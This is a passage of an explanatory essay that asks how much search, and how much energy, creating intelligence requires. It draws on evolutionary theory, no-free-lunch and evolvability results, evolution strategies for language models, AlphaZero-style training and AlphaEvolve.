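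The low end is close to the 7.9 × 10²⁰ J that direct human ancestors used, and the range equals roughly 1.6 to 160 years of the world's energy supply. The estimate is too high in one respect, because it assumes a human-sized brain in every generation, and the early generations would need far less. Better hardware than Winfield's 2014 workstation or a faster gain per generation would also lower it. Longer tests would raise it, and adding ten supporting species, each equally numerous and with brains of similar size, would make it eleven times as large.

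## Whether intelligence can be reached without extensive search

The estimate of 10²¹ to 10²³ J for evolving a brain on a computer assumes that a programmer would have to search for intelligence much as natural selection did, by testing a billion candidates. People who say that intelligence requires search could mean any of three things:

- Creating intelligence takes some search, so a designer has to test at least a few candidates that fail.
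- It takes a lot of search, whatever method the designer uses.
- It takes as much search as evolution did.

Only the last claim would make evolution's energy use a minimum for AI. The best-known arguments mostly support the weaker two.

### The case that search is unavoidable

In a 1948 report on intelligent machinery, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of search, and described three kinds. In an intellectual search, a brain looks for a combination with some desired property, such as a number that satisfies an equation. An evolutionary search is a search for a combination of genes, tested by survival. A whole community carries out a cultural search, in which each person spends about 20 years absorbing other people's techniques and may then add a few new ones.

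Turing thought the success of evolution confirmed this view to some extent. But one success shows only that a method can work. Principia Cybernetica's *The trial-and-error method* makes this point about evolution, where the evidence shows blind variation to be sufficient but not necessary.

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that blind variation and selective retention are "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge" (quoted in Cziko, 1995, *Universal Selection Theory*). Variation is blind if useful candidates are no more likely to appear than useless ones. Campbell reasoned that people who go beyond what they know have to try things and keep what works, because if they could tell in advance which step would succeed, they would already have the knowledge.

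People rarely try things at random. An engineer designing a bridge starts with formulas that rule out most bad designs. *The Principle of Blind Variation* argues that even this foresight came from earlier trial and error. This is a good argument that all knowledge has search somewhere in its history. It does not show that the next bridge will take much search, because the engineer can use the formulas without repeating the experiments behind them.

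Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, argued in 1976 that people and computers solve problems by heuristic search. A generator proposes possible solutions, a test checks them, and heuristics, or rules of thumb, guide what to try next. Without heuristics, there are soon too many possibilities to check. If chess players have 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 729 million possible sequences of six moves. Some chess programs of the time examined a million branches, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attributed much of this difference to memory, since a master can recognise about 50,000 patterns of pieces and knows which moves they suggest. They concluded that all problem-solving involves search, but that an intelligent solver needs less of it.

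Sutton (2019), by contrast, concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* from 70 years of AI research that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Go programs 20 years later also relied on search, and added learning by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton recommended that researchers give programs ways to make discoveries rather than build in what people have already discovered.

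These cases are good evidence about which methods win as computation gets cheaper, which is Sutton's explanation for the pattern, but weaker evidence about which methods are necessary. Sutton himself says that built-in knowledge always helped at first, and modern vision networks still contain some. For example, they apply the same detectors across the whole image because their designers knew that an object's position doesn't change what it is. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that such successes had also taken a great deal of human ingenuity, which should be counted too.

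### Insight and copying

An insight can sometimes eliminate every candidate without testing any. One example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. A complete board has 12,988,816 coverings, so trying every arrangement on the cut board would take a long time. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. The dominoes therefore cannot cover the board. The same argument works for a board a thousand squares wide, where trying every arrangement would be hopeless.

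Newell and Simon suggested that solving this puzzle may still take search, but through ways of looking at the problem instead of arrangements of dominoes. They may be right, since somebody has to think of the colours. But a person might consider a dozen ways of looking at the board before finding that one, compared with millions of arrangements. Their reply therefore supports the claim that some search is necessary, but not that extensive search is.

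Theory can spare engineers an extensive search. They can use the laws of motion to calculate a probe's path to Mars instead of launching thousands in random directions to find one that arrives. Whether a theory could do as much for intelligence is a central point of disagreement. Sutton thinks not, because the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", like the world they represent. If he is right, designers might use a theory to decide how a system should learn, but the system would still have to find most of the contents itself. The history of AI so far supports his view, though it cannot rule out a better theory.

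Copying avoids search more completely. Cziko gives the example of copying a program from a diskette, which lets a second computer do everything the first can without any variation or selection. Similarly, if someone could reproduce a bilingual person's neural connections in another brain, the second person would speak both languages. But Cziko argues that copying only passes knowledge on, and that somebody had to develop the original program by trial and error.

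That reply is correct about origins, but an energy budget may concern the next intelligent system rather than the first. Every newborn inherits a copy of the human genome and grows up on about 6.3 × 10¹⁰ J of food energy. By Winfield's corrected estimate, the newborn's direct ancestors alone used about 13 billion times as much. A computer that simulated a scanned human brain in enough detail would also copy a design that evolution had already produced. Engineers would have to search for a way to scan and simulate the brain, but not for its design.

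### When everything counts as search

Campbell's argument risks being true by definition. If "new" knowledge means knowledge that nobody could have foreseen, then foresight can never produce it, and no observation could count against the claim. Cziko acknowledges the problem but points out that Campbell's theory has a real rival, the view that minds passively absorb associations from experience.

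Simonton (2013) suggests in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* that the dispute has lasted more than 50 years because neither side defined "creativity" or "blindness" properly. Simonton describes each idea by its initial probability of occurring to the person, its eventual usefulness and how much the person already knew about that usefulness. Blindness can then vary by degree, from a thief guessing a bank card's PIN, who is almost completely blind, to a cook adding salt to soup, who has a good idea of what will happen.

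Gradient descent is a useful test of the definition because it does not generate candidates and keep the best. Cziko therefore treats backpropagation as an exception to Campbell's claim, along with cutting a key from the marks a lock leaves on a blank. In both cases, the environment shapes the result directly. But a network can get stuck on a poor solution, and Cziko notes that the remedy is to restart from new random weights, which is blind variation. Getting stuck matters less for today's large networks, although their developers still choose designs and settings largely by trial and error.

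A comment on the forum post *The Bitter Lesson, an article about compute vs human* points out that a definition of search also needs a set of possible candidates. Evolution did not have a fixed set. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* argues that the origin of animals is better described as construction than as search. Animal genomes are about twice as large as those of their ancestors and contain new protein parts and new kinds of gene-control circuits. A set of all possible genomes of the ancestral length would not include these larger genomes.

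If we defined search broadly enough to include deduction, gradient descent and the construction of new possibilities, intelligence would certainly require search. But we could not infer anything about energy from that, because a one-step calculation and a trillion blind guesses would both count as search. Under the narrower definition used so far, the claim that intelligence requires search could be false.

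### What decides the amount

The amount of search needed depends heavily on what each test reveals. Suppose a machine works only when all 20 of its switches are in the right position. Each switch has two positions, so the correct setting is one of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possibilities.

If the only feedback is whether the machine works, a person has to guess, which takes about 524,000 trials on average if no guess is repeated. Cziko compares this kind of problem to guessing a PIN, where a near miss is no more informative than any other failure.

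Now suppose that a dial shows a higher score for each correct switch. Someone starts with ten switches right, flips one at random and keeps the change if the score rises. With ten wrong switches out of 20, half of all flips help, so the first improvement takes two trials on average. The last one takes 20, because only one switch is still wrong. The average total is:

20 × (1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/1) ≈ 59 trials

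Finally, suppose a light comes on beside each wrong switch. One trial then shows which switches to change, and changing them all at once solves the problem. Gradient descent resembles this case, although each of its corrections is small and helps only near the current settings.

The table compares these kinds of feedback and shows what happens when the number of switches doubles. It assumes that each trial uses 90 J, the energy used in each test of Winfield's simple robot controllers.

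| What a trial reveals | Trials for 20 bits | Trials for 40 bits | Energy for 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole string is right | 524,000 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 4.9 × 10¹³ J |
| Whether changing one bit helped | 59 | 144 | 13,000 J |
| Which bits are wrong | 1, then a correction | 1, then a correction | 90 J |

Prior knowledge reduces the work too. If someone knows that the last ten switches mirror the first ten, only 1,024 possibilities remain, and blind guessing takes about 512 trials instead of 524,000.

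Misleading feedback can make a method worse than guessing. Suppose a machine works only when all 20 of its switches are set correctly, but the reading on its dial rises with each wrong switch. A person who keeps changing switches to raise the reading will end up with every switch wrong and stay there.

A solver who starts with no knowledge and gets only yes-or-no answers also needs a minimum number of them. Each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so identifying one string among 2²⁰ takes at least 20 answers on average. This proves that the solver needs 20 bits of information, but not that it has to search for them, because it could also get them by watching someone else set the switches.

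*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) uses a similar model to answer the argument that evolution has not had enough time. In the model, a player tries to guess a word of 20,000 letters from an alphabet of 40. If the player learns which letters are right after each round and keeps them, finding the word takes about 390 rounds. Guessing the whole word afresh each time would take on the order of 40²⁰⁰⁰⁰ tries, or about 10³²⁰⁰⁰ (the paper prints 10³⁴⁰⁴⁰).

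Wilf and Ewens's model makes feedback too easy to get, because an animal's survival does not show which of its genes were good. They defend the model by arguing that useful versions of many genes can spread through a population at the same time. That argument is enough to refute the calculation based on guessing everything at once, but the model's 390 rounds are not a realistic estimate of how long evolution takes.

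Better feedback would also reduce the estimated energy for evolving a brain on a computer, which was based on 100 tests for each of the 10 million bits of brain design. If every test yielded a full bit, the total would fall from 10²¹–10²³ J to 10¹⁹–10²¹ J. Feedback on many parts of the design at once could reduce it much further.

### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, if each of three candidates may be good or bad, there are eight possible problems. Any method that tests two different candidates will find at least one good one in six of the eight, even if it uses the first result to choose the second candidate. The first result gives no information about the other candidates, because the average counts every combination of good and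 bad equally.

Averaged over all problems, a method that always moves towards better scores finds the best candidate no sooner than one that always moves towards worse scores. In the light-switch example, likewise, the method that succeeds when the dial is accurate fails when the dial is misleading.

In real problems, similar candidates often get similar results, whereas most possible problems have no pattern. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, suggest that many papers would never appear if researchers had to explain how their methods escape the no-free-lunch theorems. A good explanation would identify the structure that the method uses. Wolpert and Macready also ask for this, because the existence of structure alone gives no reason to prefer one method over another. They cite the years of research spent matching algorithms to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for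 the shortest route through a set of cities.

The theorems also count only the different candidates tested, not the computation or energy each test takes. They apply to methods that use only each candidate's score, so Wolpert and Macready exclude techniques that use the scores of partial solutions. The theorems also don't cover backpropagation, because it uses the network's internal calculations.

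The no-free-lunch theorems show that a good search needs a method suited to its problem. They set no minimum on the number of candidates that anyone must test to create intelligence. The intelligent-design advocate William Dembski used the theorems to argue that evolution can do no better than random guessing. *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Wilke, 2014) gives the standard reply that evolution works only on biological problems, where small genetic changes often have small effects.

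### Universal search

In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method that can find a solution to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, as long as some program can produce one. It runs every possible program at once and gives shorter programs more time. A program that is *ℓ* bits long gets a share of about 1/2^*ℓ*. If that program would solve the problem in *T* steps on its own, universal search takes roughly:

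2^*ℓ* × *T* steps

Theorists call 2^*ℓ* a constant because it does not grow with the size of the problem, but it can be enormous. It is about a million for a 20-bit program and 10³⁰¹ for a 1,000-bit one. If running each program took only one FLOP, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4's training run would be enough to try all the programs of about 88 bits, or 11 characters of text. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP for all animal nervous systems would be enough to try all the programs of 136 bits, or 17 characters.

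No brain design is likely to fit in 17 characters, so natural selection must have been much better guided than a search through all possible programs. Levin's result gives an upper limit on the searching needed to find a solution, but does not show that any problem needs that much searching. It also assumes a reliable automatic test for solutions, which nobody has for intelligence in general.

### What evolution can learn

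The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked in 2009 which abilities natural selection can produce in a reasonable time. In his model, an organism is a rule that chooses an action for each situation, and its fitness is how closely its actions match the ideal ones. In each generation, a limited number of mutants are tested in a limited number of situations. An ability is evolvable if the number of generations needed to come close to the ideal rule grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, as *n*² or *n*³ does. If that number grew exponentially, as 2*ⁿ* does, it would soon become too large to be practical.

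Vitaly Feldman showed in 2008 that evolution in this model can achieve exactly what a restricted kind of learner can. The learner can only propose a rule and receive an estimate of how well it agrees with the right answers on average, which is a restricted form of statistical query. It never sees an individual example. Researchers can therefore apply what they know about such learners to evolution, although mutation may have to work in a specially designed way to match a given learner.

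Parity is a simple ability that does not evolve in this model. Suppose a light comes on when an odd number of certain switches are on, and the task is to work out which of 20 switches matter. There are again 2²⁰ possible answers, and every wrong one predicts the light correctly exactly half the time. A rule that is wrong about one switch scores no better than one that is wrong about ten, so selection cannot favor rules that are closer to the right answer.

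Someone who sees individual examples can solve the same problem easily. Each example gives an equation with 20 unknowns, and about 22 random examples are usually enough to solve for all of them without proposing and testing rules. Selection needs on the order of a million trials to find the same 20-bit target.

Valiant's and Feldman's results concern how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, and nobody has expressed human intelligence as a single rule of the kind the model requires. The results therefore do not establish how hard intelligence is to evolve. Since humans did evolve, selection must have had some route to intelligence. The parity example shows that a different learner may have a much shorter route to the same result.

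### How long evolution has to search

*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) calculates how long a population takes to find a gene with a new function. In its basic model, a group of useful sequences surrounds an ideal one, and all other sequences are equally useless. Selection cannot guide a population through the useless sequences, so the population drifts. Because DNA has four letters, a random sequence differs from the ideal at about three-quarters of its positions. If the population drifts closer than that, further mutations tend to take it farther away again. Unless the useful sequences extend out to that distance, the expected search time grows exponentially with the length of the gene.

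A gene of 1,000 letters has about 10⁶⁰² possible sequences. The estimated number of bacterial generations since life began is slightly less than 10¹⁴, assuming a division time of 20 to 30 minutes. Running many searches at once does not solve the problem of searching so many sequences, and recombination shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the gene's length.

Chatterjee and colleagues propose that evolution succeeds by repeatedly starting close to its target. Gene duplication, for example, can keep producing spare copies of a gene that is only a few mutations away from a new function. Suppose a copy of 1,000 letters needs two particular mutations. Each letter can change to three others, so there are 3,000 possible single mutations. The chance that the copy's first two mutations are the ones it needs, in either order, is 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or one in 4.5 million. A large population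 can produce millions of copies, so one may succeed even though most will fail.

Wilke objects that this amounts to saying that evolution succeeds where conditions allow it to. The exponential time follows from assuming flat terrain, and other assumptions can produce almost any search time. Experiments are more informative. Bacteria and simulated organisms have evolved complex new functions within a few thousand generations, and one study estimated that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the split from chimpanzees. This is strong evidence against exponential search times for the functions studied, though none is as complex as a brain.

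A path on which every mutation improves fitness can still be too long for evolution to complete. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, studied a standard model in which the effect of each gene depends on *K* others. A local peak is a genome that no single mutation can improve. When *K* is at least 2, some cases have starting points from which every uphill path to a local peak takes exponentially many steps. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no form of evolution is guaranteed to reach a local peak quickly when *K* is at least 2.

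The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares the effect to turning a mountain into a maze. A population may go on adapting there indefinitely. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) proposes possible examples in nature, from single genes to animals that learn, but leaves open how common they are. Such mazes need not have prevented intelligence from evolving, because human ancestors only had to do better than their rivals, not reach a peak.

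*All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) reviews how the length of an uphill path depends on interactions. With 20 switches that don't interact, an uphill path has at most 20 steps. If the interactions between pairs of switches form a tree, with no loops, the limit is 210 steps. In the worst case, an uphill path can pass through all 1,048,576 settings, although a method that always takes the steepest step may avoid such a path.

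Researchers have constructed a problem in which every uphill path from one starting point is exponentially long, even though each variable interacts with only a few others. The variables form a narrow chain, which a program can process in overlapping groups of at most four. The program records the best result for each of a group's possible settings (at most 16), then moves along the chain. It finds the best overall solution quickly, while any method that accepts only one improvement at a time takes exponentially long from that starting point. A designer who can see how the parts of a problem fit together may therefore need far less search than natural selection would.

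### Which of the claims survives

The claim that creating intelligence takes some search still holds for new designs, though not for copies. It rests on experience, because none of these theorems proves it. Every new kind of intelligent system so far has involved trial and error by evolution, engineers or both. Insight has reduced the number of trials, but no theory of intelligence is complete enough to let a designer get everything right the first time.

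The claim that reaching intelligence takes a lot of search is plausible but unproven. Sutton's history supports it, and so does the large share of AI developers' computing that goes to experiments. But better feedback or a better theory could still greatly reduce the amount of search needed, as in the example of the 20 switches. Proving that a lot of search is necessary would require ruling out both kinds of improvement, and no one has done that.

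Reaching intelligence does not require as much search as evolution used. Evolution gained very little information from each life, and most of the energy it used only kept organisms alive. By the estimates given earlier, developing a model like Grok 4 took at most about 1/66,000 of the energy that direct human ancestors used. Such a model does not match people at everything. It also learned from text written by people, who are themselves products of evolution, so it is not an independent repeat of evolution. But AI developers already have that text, so they do not need to repeat the evolution that produced its writers.

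A particular ability could still require extensive search if the only useful feedback came from whole lifetimes in a world as complex as the natural one. No ability is known to meet this condition.

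## How AI development pays for its search

AI developers search when they set a model's weights, choose its design, let it practise on problems and, once people are using it, let it try several routes to an answer. They also draw on a great deal of trial and error already done by game engines, earlier models and the people who wrote the training text, and copying those results takes little energy.

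### Where the search happens

The energy records for Olmo 3, the open model family described earlier, cover three of the four.

| Where developers search | What varies | What they test it against | Energy for Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every weight, slightly, at each step | Error on the training data | 7.0 × 10¹² J (all final runs) |
| Design | Settings and mixtures of data | Results of trial runs | 3.0 × 10¹³ J |
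| Practice | The model's attempts at problems | Software that checks answers | 3.5 × 10¹¹ J (one reasoning model, included in the top row) |

Setting the weights counts as search only on the broad definition given earlier, which includes gradient descent.

Choosing the design took four times as much energy as the final runs, even though developers can keep each trial small. They measure small runs, fit a curve to the results and use it to plan the large one, a method explained in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) tested a version of this method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Results on small boards predicted results on larger ones. Perfect play took seven times as much computation with each step up in board size, so training one perfect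 player for every smaller board takes, in total, about a sixth as much computation as training one for the largest.

Practice, or reinforcement learning, provides much less feedback than training on text. A right-or-wrong verdict on a 10,000-token attempt carries at most one bit, while training text supplies a correct token at every position. Developers also have to build the problems and the software that checks the answers. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports spending $891,000 to build about 45,000 environments for programming practice, and another $576,000 to sample attempts and select tasks of useful difficulty.

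The cost of search during use varies widely. Theorem-proving systems try many proofs until a checking program accepts one. *h1* (2026) compares their costs on PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems. One system solved 95.5% of them at an average of $5.80 per problem, while another, Hilbert, cost an estimated $244 or so per problem. Developers measure these costs in different ways, so the gap is only approximate. Couch estimates that Anthropic needed about 85 MW to earn $10 billion a year, which works out to roughly 270,000 J per dollar. At that rate, $5.80 corresponds to 1.6 million J, enough to run a 20 W brain for 22 hours. Cheaper models probably use more energy per dollar.

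### Gradients and fitness scores

Suppose a model has two weights, and its score rises by 3 for each unit added to weight A and falls by 1 for each unit added to weight B. Backpropagation computes both slopes, 3 and −1, in one backward pass through the network. An evolutionary method uses only each candidate's total score.

| Change to A | Change to B | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 |
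| +1 | −1 | +4 |
| −1 | +1 | −4 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 |

The top row alone suggests raising both weights, which is wrong for B. Nothing in the score of 2 shows which weight helped. Evolution strategies, a family of methods that dates from the 1960s, get round this by combining many candidates. In the modern version, the software multiplies each candidate's changes by its score and averages the results:

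A: (2 + 4 + 4 + 2) ÷ 4 = 3

B: (2 − 4 − 4 + 2) ÷ 4 = −1

Four tests recover both slopes here because the candidates happen to cover every combination. With billions of weights, no practical number of candidates comes close to covering every combination, so most of each step is random.

Testing a candidate takes less computation than calculating a gradient. Training uses six FLOP per weight on each token, about two to run the model and four to work backwards through it. A test only requires running the model, so testing 30 candidates takes about as much computation as calculating ten gradients on the same text.

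Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) revived the method at OpenAI in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, using it to train networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Up to 1,440 processors each tested random changes and sent the others only a score. Every processor had the others' random seeds, so it could reconstruct their changes. A simulated human figure learned to walk in under ten minutes. On most Atari games the method needed 3 to 10 times as much data as a gradient-based method, though a threefold reduction in computation partly offset this.

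These networks had at most a few million weights, and researchers generally assumed that the method could not cope with billions. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that it could. They adjusted every weight in language models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, with only 30 candidates per step. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number from a given set, such as 45 from 3, 7 and 8. (One answer is 3 × (7 + 8).)

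| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

All the methods used the same number of test problems. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of the reinforcement-learning methods for each model and left their own fixed, so the comparison was not biased towards evolution. But the comparison used only one kind of puzzle. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) found that their own evolutionary method only roughly matched GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, when they tuned Qwen models.

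Sarkar and colleagues reduced the computation needed for large populations with a method called EGGROLL. A square table of weights 4,096 wide normally needs 16.8 million random numbers for each candidate. EGGROLL can instead draw 8,192 numbers, as one column and one row, and multiply them to fill the table. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights. Kaya and Hashemi calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) that the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the random error of each step at that width.

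EGGROLL raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 7% to 33% in 12 hours on 32 chips. If each chip used as much energy per hour as Grok 4's, the run used about 1.8 × 10⁹ J, a seventh of what a brain uses in 20 years. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time.

Training a model from scratch is a harder test because there is no earlier gradient descent to build on. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model this way, with up to 1,048,576 candidates per step. With the largest population, it predicted text slightly better than a gradient-trained model of similar dimensions but took around 180 times as many chip-hours. With a population of two, it did much worse. The gradient-trained model had a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training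 method.

A factor of 180 is still far smaller than the factor for Hinton's one-weight-at-a-time method, which would be at least 390,000 in a network of this size. Multiplying the energy of Grok 4's final run by 180 gives 2 × 10¹⁷ J, about 1/4,000 of the energy that direct human ancestors used. But nobody has shown that the factor stays this low for large models, and it may well grow.

### Why thirty candidates can be enough

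Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, worked out how little of each step is useful. For a model with *d* weights and *N* candidates, the ratio of irrelevant to useful movement is about:

√(*d* ÷ *N*) = √(7 × 10⁹ ÷ 30) ≈ 15,000

For every unit the model moves in the right direction, it moves 15,000 units in directions that don't help with the task. It still improves, because a pretrained model can drift a long way at random without getting worse. Adding candidates reduces the drift and leaves the useful movement unchanged. Once the drift is small enough to be harmless, adding more candidates doesn't help, which happened at about 30 candidates in these experiments.

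The model kept improving even when all 30 candidates scored worse than it did, although Salimans and colleagues had considered it crucial that some candidates do better. Dailey and colleagues explain that random changes to billions of weights all have almost the same total size, so they do about the same general damage. The changes differ in how far they happen to point in a useful direction, and the candidates' relative scores still reflect that difference. Smaller changes produced more candidates that beat the model, but progress was slower because the differences between their scores were mostly noise. Moving towards the best candidate worked less well than averaging all 30.

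No candidate survives in this process, so it is more like estimating a slope than natural selection. Each of the main experiments ran for 500 steps and tested 30 candidates on 800 problems at every step, which took 12 million attempted answers to teach one kind of puzzle.

Even 30 candidates per step may be more than necessary. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved capable models with two candidates per step after they stopped rescaling the scores at each step. They attribute much of the disagreement over population size to how researchers design and rescale the scores. With right-or-wrong marking, for instance, two candidates often get the same score, so comparing them doesn't show which way to change the model.

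*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) reports that developers can tune a pretrained model effectively by adjusting far fewer numbers than it has weights. Fine-tuning takes little search because the model has already learned most of what a new task needs during pretraining.

Gan and Isola (2026) go further in *Neural Thickets*, arguing that many small changes to a large pretrained model would improve it. Their method creates thousands of randomly changed versions of the model, keeps the 50 best and combines their answers by vote. It mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning for the same training computation, though each answer takes 50 times as much computation as one from a single model. In a small demonstration with curves instead of language, the method worked on a network trained on a variety of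 curves and failed on an untrained one.

Two papers give good reasons to doubt the explanation, if not the scores. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left every weight unchanged and added random numbers to the model's output scores. This worked as well as random weight changes or better on most reasoning tasks, so much of the gain seems to come from varied answers and voting. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) retested the best 20 of 300 random changes on new arithmetic problems. On average only a fifth still helped, and in 6 of the 18 models none did. These results count against random guessing more than against evolution strategies, which produce a single changed model that needs no vote.

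Gradient descent on text therefore paid for most of what the 30 candidates appear to achieve.

### Moving search from play into training

A program can look ahead during a game or learn beforehand which positions are good. Jones measured how far one can replace the other, using Hex-playing programs trained with the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. In this method, a network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network trains on the resulting games. Each round stores some of what the search found in the network's weights.

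For the same playing strength, ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search during play. If the original training took energy *T* and each move took *p*, the extra training costs 9*T* and saves 14/15 of *p* on every later move. It pays for itself after:

9*T* ÷ (14*p* ÷ 15) ≈ 9.6 × *T* ÷ *p* moves

A player whose training took as much energy as a million moves would have to make 9.6 million moves to benefit. The exchange also has a limit, since a player can't search fewer than one position. Jones was surprised by how favourable the rate was, and suggested that it isn't better still because training has to prepare the player for every position, while search during play has to solve only the one on the board.

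Even during training, such systems use most of their computation for search. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which applied AlphaZero's method to the games Connect Four and Pentago, reports that updating the weights took much less computation than generating the games by search. The total energy can be small, though. Jones's program learned perfect play on the 9 × 9 board in just under three hours on one graphics card. At the card's rated 250 watts, that is 2.7 million J, the energy a human brain uses in a day and a half.

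In chess, one program can learn from another's search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to score every legal move in every position from 10 million games that people had played online. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict those scores. The network plays by rating each legal move once and picking the one it rates highest, without considering the opponent's replies.

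| Player | Looks ahead during play? | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as used for the scores | Yes | 2713 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2318 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | Yes | 2620 | 99.6% |

The ratings come from games against other programs. Against people, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the network can't have memorised its moves. But the 414-point gap means it would score only about 8% in a match against its teacher. Search also adds 300 points to the rating of Leela, a separate engine, so training has not yet replaced all of the search.

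The network's skill came from about 8,864 days of processor time spent running Stockfish. At 10 W per processor, that is 7.7 × 10⁹ J, more than half of what a brain uses in 20 years. The people who played the games may have used far more energy. If a game lasted ten minutes, the two players' brains used 24,000 J, and 10 million games took 2.4 × 10¹¹ J. The players were playing for fun and would have used the energy anyway. Stockfish's own evaluation network had learned from an earlier version of the engine, which relied on rules of thumb that generations of human players had worked out from lost games. The network's instant moves therefore depend on those players' search as well as Stockfish's.

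### Text as stored search

Human writing stores the results of search on a much larger scale. A recipe, a proof or a bridge-building manual records what worked after many people had tried things that didn't, a process Turing called cultural search. Writing also reflects biological search, though less directly, because people's evolved brains shaped what they found worth describing and how they divided the world into words.

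Training text holds far more information than natural selection stored in human DNA. At five letters a word and the usual estimate of about one bit per letter, 25 trillion words hold roughly 10¹⁴ bits. That is around 200,000 times the working estimate for the human genome, although some of the text is duplicated or trivial. Writing it took people up to 3 × 10¹⁶ J, excluding the energy spent on the experiments, failed harvests and collapsed bridges they learned from. Whether any of this energy counts toward AI's total depends on the accounting boundary discussed earlier, but the text lets developers use the results without repeating the work.

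Text is an incomplete record of how people solve problems. Writers of proofs, for example, mostly leave out their failed attempts, which may be one reason why models still benefit from practice on problems. Developers can now store some of the search as well. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models of 2 to 9 billion weights on 30,445 records of earlier evolutionary searches, covering 355 optimisation tasks. Those searches used energy once, and the trained models can draw on them for new problems.

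### Language models that propose programs

A language model can also supply the candidates in an evolutionary search. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it maintains a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. The language model rewrites parts of some of the better programs. A separate program runs and scores the new versions, and the best join the population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, adds that AlphaEvolve keeps some variety among the survivors so that the search doesn't settle on one kind of solution too early.

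AlphaEvolve improves programs through variation and selection, as evolution does, but its changes come from a language model trained on millions of programs. The model tends to write code that runs, whereas random changes usually break a program. People wrote both the working code that AlphaEvolve starts with and the programs used to train the model.

The search also takes human work while it runs. A user must supply a problem statement, a first program and a way to score the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months adjusting their goals and scoring rules before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. A badly chosen score steers the search toward the wrong goal, like the misleading dial in the example of the 20 switches. The rest of the method is easier to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported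 results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

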